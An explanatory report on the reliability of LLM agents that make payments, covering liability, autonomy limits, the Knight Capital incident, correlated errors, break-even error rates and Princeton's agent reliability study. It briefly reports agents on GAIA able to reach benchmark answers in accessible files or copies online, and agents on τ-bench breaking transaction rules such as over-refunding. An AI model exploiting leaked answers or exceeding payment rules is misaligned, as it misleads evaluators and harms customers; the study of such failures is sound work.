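On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents, in which they called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient". PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their warning that consumers do not know whether they will be protected or whom to approach when something goes wrong. Bank of America later said it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

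This seems to contradict Mondaq's commentary, which describes the division of risk between customers and banks as sufficiently clear. But the commentary does find a gap in how risk is divided between the customer and the company that provides the agent. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the customer's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer can argue that any ticket had to be usable, and the provider can reply that nobody specified a minimum connection time. A court would then have to decide what the underspecified instruction meant, based on what the customer typed, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

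Many of the people Quick and colleagues interviewed favoured treating such mistakes like those of a human agent. Merchants and payment processors would owe nothing, and the customer and the agent's provider would settle the loss between them. This is fair to a shop that delivered what the agent ordered, but less attractive for a customer who has to pursue a software company over 100 mugs, especially as some developers disclaim liability in their licence terms. If the provider does pay, it may have little chance of recovering the money from the LLM company, because Stern and Greenwood found that many LLM companies' terms place most of the liability on the firms that build agents with their models.

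The Electronic Fund Transfer Act may not cover payments in stablecoins. Quick and colleagues point out that the act does not define the "funds" it protects, that few courts have considered the question, and that the stablecoin law of 2025 did not answer it. A customer whose agent pays in stablecoins may therefore have neither a card dispute procedure nor clear rights under the act.

The six banks also noted that dispute procedures leave out some of the relevant parties. In an ordinary card dispute over the 100 mugs, the cardholder's bank deals with the merchant's bank, each representing its own customer. The provider whose software ordered the mugs has no role, so unless it is liable under another contract, the cardholder or the merchant bears the loss.

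## Scale of autonomy: how one error becomes many

If the accounts-payable agent pays one supplier the wrong amount, the company has one payment to correct. It may have thousands if the agent processes a whole weekend's payments with the same fault. The number depends on the agent's scale of autonomy, which means how many actions it can take, how fast, with what permissions, and for how long before a person checks.

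### Four quantities

The company could run the same agent, with the same model, in either of these settings:

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 400 a month | 10,000 a month |
| Top speed | 20 an hour | 200 an hour |
| Permissions | Approved suppliers, up to 1,000 euros each | Any account, up to 10,000 euros each |
| Time between human checks | 1 hour | 24 hours |

The number of payments determines how many errors to expect. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent makes about 2 a month in the narrow setting and 50 in the wide one. The other three quantities determine how bad a single bad day can get:

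```
most money at risk = top speed x time between checks x largest payment

narrow:   20 x  1 x  1,000 euros  =      20,000 euros
wide:    200 x 24 x 10,000 euros  =  48,000,000 euros
```

The company probably doesn't have 48 million euros in its account, so the real maximum is lower. But because the quantities multiply, three changes that each look moderate have increased the exposure by a factor of 2,400. More frequent checks would reduce it, but only up to a point. At 200 payments an hour, a clerk who confirmed every one would have 18 seconds for each. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic.

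None of these quantities measures how capable the model is. Stein (2026) makes a similar distinction in *How are AI agents used?*, where autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, the ability to pursue complex goals depends mostly on the model and its memory, and the range of possible actions depends on the tools. A voice assistant that asks its user before most steps has little autonomy, while a coding agent can carry out many steps from a single prompt. Stein treats permissions as separate from autonomy, but it makes sense to count them together here because a payment loss depends on both. A weak agent with unrestricted access to a bank account can lose far more than a strong one that can only read the statements.

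### Errors across steps

The agent may take 20 steps before it makes a payment, such as finding the order, reading the amount and looking for a credit note. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, nearly one payment in five will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). To reduce that to 0.5% of payments, the agent would have to make no more than about one mistake in 4,000 steps.

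Correcting mistakes along the way helps a great deal. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and each payment takes 20 steps, a check that corrects 80% of mistakes after each step leaves 96% of payments free of uncorrected mistakes (0.998^20). More autonomy usually reduces this benefit, because the agent takes more steps before anyone could correct it.

Assuming that mistakes are independent gives a result close to the worst case, so dropping the assumption could not lower the share of error-free payments by much. That share is 80% if no two mistakes fall on the same invoice, which is the worst case, and 99% if they all fall on the same few difficult invoices.

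However, linked mistakes can be harder to notice. If the agent picks the wrong supplier early on, everything it retrieves afterwards will match that supplier, so a consistency check will not detect the error.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose the agent misreads a letter and stores the wrong bank details for a supplier that sends one 2,000-euro invoice every working day. If a clerk reviews changed bank details each evening, the company sends at most one payment to the wrong account. If the company learns of the problem from a reminder a month later, it will have sent about 21 payments, worth 42,000 euros.

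The agent made only one mistake. A test that compared each payment with the stored details would mark all 21 as correct, so the measured error rate would be zero.

Like a long gap between checks, speed lets an error affect more payments before anyone catches it. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) attributes the new risks of agents primarily to "the ability for something to be done at pace". An agent that makes 200 payments an hour can do as much damage in two hours as the agent in the narrow setting, which makes 400 payments a month, can do in a month.

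### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars through a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the incident in its settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was preparing it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

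In late July 2012 a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with an unwanted long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

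Knight lacked several ordinary checks. It did not require a second technician to review the installation, and no software compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

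Knight also had a warning. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

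Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The company later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

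### Would an LLM agent fail in the same way?

Knight's router was deterministic and contained no language model. The case therefore provides no evidence of how often LLM agents make mistakes and only weak evidence of what kind they make.

The incident is much better evidence about what happens after a mistake. The router could trade at high speed, with no enforced firm-wide limit and no automatic check on its output. Those conditions would have turned almost any repeated error into a large loss, whether it came from old code or from a model that misread an instruction.

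An LLM agent would probably lose money more slowly than Knight's router, which averaged about 1,500 trades a second, because a model often needs seconds to write a single tool call. An agent could approach that speed only if the company ran a great many copies or gave it a tool that submits payments in bulk. But bulk payment files are common in accounts payable, and one tool call could release thousands of payments.

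An LLM agent's fault could also be harder to find. Knight's engineers could in principle have found the old code by comparing the eighth server with the other seven. If an agent goes wrong on 1 invoice in 200 and behaves differently on a rerun, the company has no such obvious comparison to make. Changing the agent's instructions while it is still making payments could also make matters worse, as the Knight engineers' failed repair did.

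### When copies share a fault

Copies of an agent have the same model, and within one company they usually have the same instructions and tools. If one copy misreads "1.250,00" on an invoice, the others probably will too, whereas human clerks have different habits and will usually make different mistakes.

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a month and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the average is 50 a month and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is:

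```
sqrt(10,000 x 0.005 x 0.995)  =  about 7
```

Most months will have between 36 and 64 errors. Now suppose instead that a single shared fault has a 0.5% chance of spoiling all 10,000 payments in a month, and that otherwise none go wrong. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is:

```
10,000 x sqrt(0.005 x 0.995)  =  about 705
```

In the earlier example of 4,000-euro payments with 40% never recovered, each error costs 1,600 euros, so both cases cost 80,000 euros a month on average. The company loses roughly that amount every month if errors are independent, but with the shared fault it loses nothing in 199 months out of 200 and 16 million euros in the other.

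A real fault will rarely spoil everything. It might affect only invoices in one format or from one country. But even a weak link between errors has a large effect. If *r* is the correlation between errors on any two of the *n* payments, and *p* is the chance that each is wrong, the standard deviation is:

```
sqrt(n x p x (1 - p) x (1 + (n - 1) x r))
```

This gives 7 when r = 0 and 705 when r = 1. When r = 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small trial, it gives 71, ten times the figure under independence.

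Shared faults also make trials misleading. A company that checks 10,000 payments in one month and finds no errors could normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.03%. With the shared fault, it would find no errors in 99.5% of months, even though the long-run error rate is 0.5%. Checking more payments in the same month would not help, because the fault affects either all of a month's payments or none of them.

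Random sampling may spread the errors out a little, since copies of the model will not all make the same choice when its probability is split between several readings. It won't help when the model gives the wrong reading a probability of 99%.

Models from different developers may make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similarities in architecture and training from human feedback may be responsible. It also found signs that some answers had leaked into the models' training data.

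These correlations probably overstate how far the models share faults. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two careful forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 percentage points in the same direction, even though they share no fault. A forecast also differs from an account number, which the agent can look up.

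*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose two models are always right on 80% of invoices and right half the time, independently, on the other 20%. Each is 90% accurate. If one ignored difficulty, one would expect both to be wrong on 1% of invoices (0.1 × 0.1). In fact both are wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), even though neither model influences the other and they share no fault.

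Whatever the cause of the 5%, if the company uses the second model to check the first, the check will miss half of the first model's errors instead of a tenth. But the cause affects the remedy. A third model would also tend to get the hard invoices wrong, so the company might do better to send invoices in unusual formats to a clerk.

### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

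These figures are less reassuring for payments. Nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, and finance accounted for no more than a few percent. The study also counts calls rather than tasks. If the accounts-payable agent makes 20 calls for each invoice and only the last one sends money, 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every completed task includes an irreversible call. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls and tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated.

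The study's other data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median run lasted about 45 seconds.

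Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can test and change before release, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. The same approach is poorly suited to instant payments, because an interruption ten seconds later comes after the money has gone.

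Data on the tools agents use suggest that agents are gaining autonomy, including in finance. Many agents connect to outside software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), using tools that developers publish in programs called MCP servers. Stein examined 177,436 of these tools and found that the share of downloads going to tools that take action, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, but there were more action tools for high-stakes financial occupations than the overall pattern predicted.

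The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorted over 1,000 finance-focused MCP servers into five levels of autonomy. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new servers could carry out transactions such as asset transfers, with the sharpest increase in the last month. But AISI relied on public listings and did not verify what the publishers claimed. A published server may have no users, and Stein's downloads may come from developers experimenting. Both sources are therefore better evidence of what agents could do than of what firms let them do.

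Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, about 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives the number of full responses as 105, so the 2% is about two firms, and the results describe the participants rather than the whole sector.

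Payments were among the tasks firms were most reluctant to hand over to agents. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

An industry survey produced a very different result. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two results may be compatible if "autonomy" in the second survey includes agents that act within tight limits. A firm comparing itself with others would learn more from the four quantities than from whether agents are described as autonomous.

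### Could a shared fault spread beyond one firm?

If many firms build agents on the same few models, a fault in one model could affect them all at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier theory by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave everyone worse off than varied, noisier judgments would, because it fails for everyone at the same time.

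Financial firms share suppliers. Lewis Silkin notes that in the UK survey, the three largest providers in each category accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported for access to models and 79% for cloud and computing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that advances in AI are deepening interconnections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July, also says risks are likely to shift from harm within a single firm toward harm across the system as firms delegate more.

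One reply is that firms using the same model still give it different instructions, data and limits. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* provides some indirect support, reporting that firms using AI for cyber defence found the surrounding tools, workflows and controls more important to their results than the model itself. But that finding is about the models' usefulness in a different kind of work, so it does not establish that their errors differ from firm to firm.

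The reply is stronger for some faults than for others. If an agent confuses two suppliers because their names are similar in one company's records, other companies are unaffected. If a model misreads European number formats, different instructions may change how often it does so, but every firm that receives invoices in those formats is exposed. A fault in the provider's own software, like the sampling error that Anthropic reported in September 2025, can affect customers regardless of their instructions. Limits reduce what each firm loses, but they don't stop the errors from happening at the same time.

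The same reply also implies that errors within one firm are more closely linked, because all the firm's copies share its instructions, data and limits. A company therefore can't use its differences from other companies to justify a lower estimate of its own worst month.

Simultaneous errors can become systemic when they increase other firms' losses. If two manufacturers overpay their suppliers on the same day, neither makes the other's loss larger, but firms that all sell the same share push its price down and increase one another's losses. Breeden says the main concern about trading agents is that they could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Payments could cause comparable trouble if many customers' agents withdrew deposits from the same bank at once.

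In both cases, the agents may be doing what their users asked. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects such effects could arise even when each system works as intended. A lower error rate would not prevent them, so they fall partly outside operational risk when that term means failures in one firm's processes.

Nobody has yet measured how closely payment agents' errors coincide across firms. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations of which features of an agent's design lead to herding. These simulations could test whether different instructions are enough to make agents built on the same model behave differently. For now, the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and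 Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical.

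## How much reliability is enough, and how it can be shown

An agent can make mistakes and still be worth using. If the accounts-payable agent saves a clerk time on every task, the company can accept some errors, and how many depends on what each one costs.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the agent saves the company *b* euros on each task, after the cost of running it, and each error costs *L* euros that the company never recovers. If the agent gets a proportion *p* of its tasks wrong, then on average:

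```
gain per task = b - p x L
```

The gain is positive only if *p* is less than b/L, which is the break-even error rate. With a saving of 3 euros per task, the limit varies enormously with the loss:

| Unrecovered loss per error | Break-even error rate | Average result per task if the agent errs 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | 60% | Gain of 2.98 euros |
| 1,600 euros | 0.19% | Loss of 5 euros |
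| 2 million euros | 0.00015% | Loss of 9,997 euros |

In the earlier example, redoing a wrong summary cost 5 euros, and a wrong payment lost 1,600 euros on average. An agent with a 0.5% error rate is therefore at less than a hundredth of the break-even rate for summaries, but almost three times the break-even rate for payments. Over 10,000 payments a month, it saves 30,000 euros of clerks' time but loses 80,000 euros through wrong payments.

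The formula assumes that the company keeps the 3 euros even when the agent gets the task wrong. If an error also cancels the saving, the limit becomes b/(b + L). That lowers the limit to 37.5% for summaries but barely changes it for payments.

### When one loss would bankrupt the company

The break-even rate uses the average loss per error, which can obscure a rare, very large loss. If the agent that makes 50 ordinary payment errors a month also makes one error every ten years that loses 800,000 euros, the average loss per error rises from 1,600 euros to about 1,730, and the break-even rate falls only from 0.19% to 0.17%. A company that could not survive losing 800,000 euros would learn almost nothing about that danger from such a small change.

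The risk of an error that would bankrupt the company needs a separate limit. Suppose an agent makes 120,000 payments a year for a company, and an error on any of them would lose 2 million euros, enough to bankrupt it. At the break-even error rate of 0.00015%, the company should expect 0.18 such errors a year. Their average cost is 360,000 euros a year, the same amount the agent saves. But the company has a 16% chance of bankruptcy each year, and an 83% chance over ten years. Once bankrupt, it can't use later savings to make up the loss.

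If the owners will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy each year, the agent's error rate must be below about:

```
0.001 / 120,000 = 0.00000083%
```

This limit is 180 times lower than the break-even rate. It depends on how many payments the agent makes, because each one is another chance of the fatal error, but not on how much the agent saves. A company that doubles the number of payments has to halve the limit. A larger company with 50 million euros in reserve could use the break-even rate for the same payments.

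### What it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose the company tests its agent on *n* payments and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a rare error may simply not have come up. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives, for small *p*:

```
n = 3 / p   (approximately)
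```

After *n* trials without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Limit to show | Error-free trials needed | Time at 10,000 payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1,600 | About 5 days |
| 0.00015% | 2 million | Almost 17 years |

The number of trials matches the loss in euros only because the saving happens to be 3 euros. The rule is too rough for a limit as high as 60%, but an exact calculation shows that four correct summaries in a row would be enough.

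"95% confidence" means that an agent whose true error rate was at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good agents can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, well below the 0.19% limit, has only a 20% chance of getting through 1,600 payments without a mistake (0.999^1600). If the company finds one error, it needs about 2,530 payments in total, with no further errors, to support the same limit. It has to plan for this before the test starts, because a company that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually approve a bad agent.

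The rule also depends on three conditions that a payment trial can easily break. One is that the trials are independent. Errors caused by a shared fault are not independent, and running 16 invoices 100 times each does not give 1,600 independent trials, because all 16 may be easy for the agent to process correctly.

The trials must also resemble live work. A company that tests on tidy invoices from regular suppliers will learn little about how the agent handles blurred scans, credit notes and unfamiliar currencies. Someone also has to know the right answer for each test payment. If the answer key is wrong more than 0.19% of the time, the company can't use it to confirm an error rate of 0.19%.

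Finally, the model must stay the same throughout the test. A test of 1,600 payments can finish before the provider changes the model, but no provider will keep a model unchanged for a 17-year test. Testing must start again with each new model, although the company may reasonably expect it to resemble the old one.

Other industries also face this problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that this target had been met through flights alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. Safety engineers also analyse how parts of a system can fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors.

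A company can do something similar by testing the agent and a separate check on its payments. If the agent errs on 0.1% of payments and the check misses 0.15% of those errors, wrong payments go out at this rate:

```
0.001 x 0.0015 = 0.0000015 = 0.00015%
```

To support the two figures separately, the company needs 3,000 correct payments from the agent and a check that catches all of 2,000 planted errors. That is 5,000 trials instead of 2 million. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the check is as good at catching the agent's real errors as the planted ones. If the check is another copy of the same model, it will probably miss many of the errors the agent makes, and the real rate of uncaught errors could be hundreds of times higher than the product.

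### Succeeding every time

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread across tasks. The measure pass^k, the chance of success on all *k* attempts at the same task, helps show this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, pass^k is s^k. For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of the values for each task.

Two agents could each get 90% of their payments right, on average, on the same set of ten invoices. One has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. The other always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong, perhaps because that invoice uses an unusual number format.

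| | 90% on every invoice | Nine always right, one always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| pass^12 | 28% | 90% |

The company can make good use of the second agent by sending invoices in that format to a clerk. This wouldn't work for the first agent, which might get any invoice wrong. The last row matters for a supplier that sends nearly the same invoice every month. If those invoices are similar enough to count as the same task, the first agent has a 28% chance of paying all twelve correctly in a year.

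However, pass^k is limited as a measure for payments because it treats all failures alike. An agent that sometimes consults a clerk unnecessarily can score the same as one that sometimes pays the wrong supplier.

### Princeton's measurements

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several aspects of reliability separately from the average success rate. The first version of this Princeton University study covered 14 models. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

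| Dimension | What they measured | An equivalent in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | The agent pays the same invoice on every run |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction | The agent copes with a new date format |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is less confident about payments it gets wrong |
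| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | The agent rarely pays the wrong amount, and any excess is small |

They calculated twelve metrics. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2s − 1)^2, where *s* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

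The tests used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions taken from GAIA require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench is closer to payments because the agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. A τ-bench task counts as a success only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

The researchers ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero for the models that allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An LLM, GPT-4o, then read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

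Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents coped well with failing tools, but several models did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest this is because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

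On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was an error in a financial transaction, such as refunding more than the customer paid, applying a credit of the wrong value or charging the wrong amount. Recent models broke far fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare.

### What the newer results show

The researchers publish updated scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it does not include any released after May 2026. The 15 agents' reliability scores across both benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while their accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%.

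The table compares the oldest model in the study with two newer ones, using the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* from Princeton's site.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
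| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Almost all of the rise in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, and much of that gain may simply reflect higher accuracy. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 if it were right 20.5% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 79.5% of the time. These scores are very close to the two models' actual scores, so predictability could have risen without any improvement in how well the agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

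Consistency rose by only 0.10 and robustness did not rise, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But the old model's scores left little room for improvement, partly because a model that fails most tasks can fail them very consistently. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% but a consistency of just 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

The τ-bench scores also seem to come from three runs per task rather than the five that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% on the 26 tasks matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but it doesn't match any whole number of successes in 130 runs. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it had mixed results on five tasks and succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19. Its pass^3, the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all three runs, is then about 70%, roughly ten points below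 its accuracy.

The safety score also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 but broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, or about 5 out of 78. The score multiplies this rate by an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. A high-severity violation therefore counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas in the break-even table a 2-million-euro loss counts 400,000 times as much as a 5-euro loss.

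### Limits of the study

The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives examples, such as answer keys with the wrong passenger details and tasks that an agent could pass only by cancelling a flight against the airline's policy. A company that writes its own payment tests could easily make similar mistakes.

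The remaining 26 tasks are too few to establish a low error rate. Even a perfect score would support only the claim that an agent fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks, and rerunning the same tasks would add little evidence.

In the first version of the study, agents tested on GAIA could find the correct answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers have closed both routes. They also corrected the outcome consistency formula, which had scored any task with mixed results as zero. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five now scores 0.36, so the lower consistency figures from early 2026 are out of date.

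The violation counts depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and an LLM can misread a refund as easily as an agent can. The researchers acknowledge this and that they tested each benchmark with only one harness, the software around the model. A company with a better harness could get better results. The study is good evidence that a higher success rate does not bring equal gains in every kind of reliability, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agent will pay the wrong supplier.

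### Using the agent's confidence

If the agent could flag the payments it was likely to get wrong, the company could send those to a clerk and let the agent make the rest. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 95 out of every 100 payments right among those it rates at 95% confidence. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues grouped tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate.

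With a saving of 3 euros and a possible loss of 1,600, the agent should pay only if its chance of being right is above about 99.8%. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same kind of threshold for benchmark questions. But a rating from 0 to 100 is a crude way to express it, since the last point covers everything from 99% to 100%. To check that payments rated 100 go wrong less than 0.19% of the time, the company would need 1,600 error-free payments with that rating.

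To help the company choose which payments to check, an agent's confidence ratings need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give lower ratings to the payments the agent gets wrong. An agent that is right on 99.5% of payments and reports 99.5% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which payments are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 payments, and a clerk reviews the 1,000 payments with the lowest ratings and corrects every error among them. If the ratings don't predict errors, the clerk catches about 5, and the other 9,000 payments still have an error rate of 0.5%. If 40 of the errors are among the 1,000 reviewed payments, the other 9,000 contain 10 errors, a rate of 0.11%, which is below the break-even rate.

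Current agents may not discriminate this well. In the Princeton study, calibration improved in recent models, but all agents were overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, dropping their lowest-confidence tasks improved accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. GPT-5.5 did better on one measure. In random pairs of one successful and one failed run, it gave the successful run the higher confidence rating 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is uncertain because there were only about 16 failed runs.

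### The argument for withholding payments

The case against letting the agent pay invoices without supervision, even if it summarises them well, runs as follows:

1. Automating a task pays off only if the agent's error rate is below b/L.
2. An error usually costs far more in a payment than in a summary, while the saving per task is similar.
3. An agent can therefore be good enough to summarise invoices but not good enough to pay them.
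4. Neither its record on summaries nor its score on a public benchmark shows that its error rate on payments is below the lower limit.
5. The company should therefore not let it pay unsupervised until it has tested the agent on payments or reduced the possible loss.

The first step is arithmetic, and if anything it is too lenient, because a company that might go bankrupt needs a stricter limit. The claim about costs has exceptions in both directions. A mistaken 20-euro refund loses at most about 20 euros, so the agent could get up to 15% of such refunds wrong before the company lost money. A wrong summary, on the other hand, can be expensive if a clerk relies on it to pay an invoice. Paying an invoice may also save more time than summarising it, but it would have to save 320 times as much to offset the difference in losses.

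The claim about evidence is the most open to change, and it does not imply that the agent is unsafe. A payment agent with a narrow task and good data might already have an error rate of 0.05%, and the company could show that the rate is below 0.19% with a few thousand careful trials. If the average loss is 1,600 euros, the company therefore has reason to test the agent before deployment, and the agent may well pass. If a loss of 2 million euros is possible, testing the agent will not be enough on its own.

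Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when it assists a person but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Will better models solve the problem?

One objection is that this weakness is temporary. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for Claude 3 Haiku two years earlier. The researchers concede that a perfect agent would need no separate reliability tests. In *New Paper*, an article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a straight-line projection of their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years.

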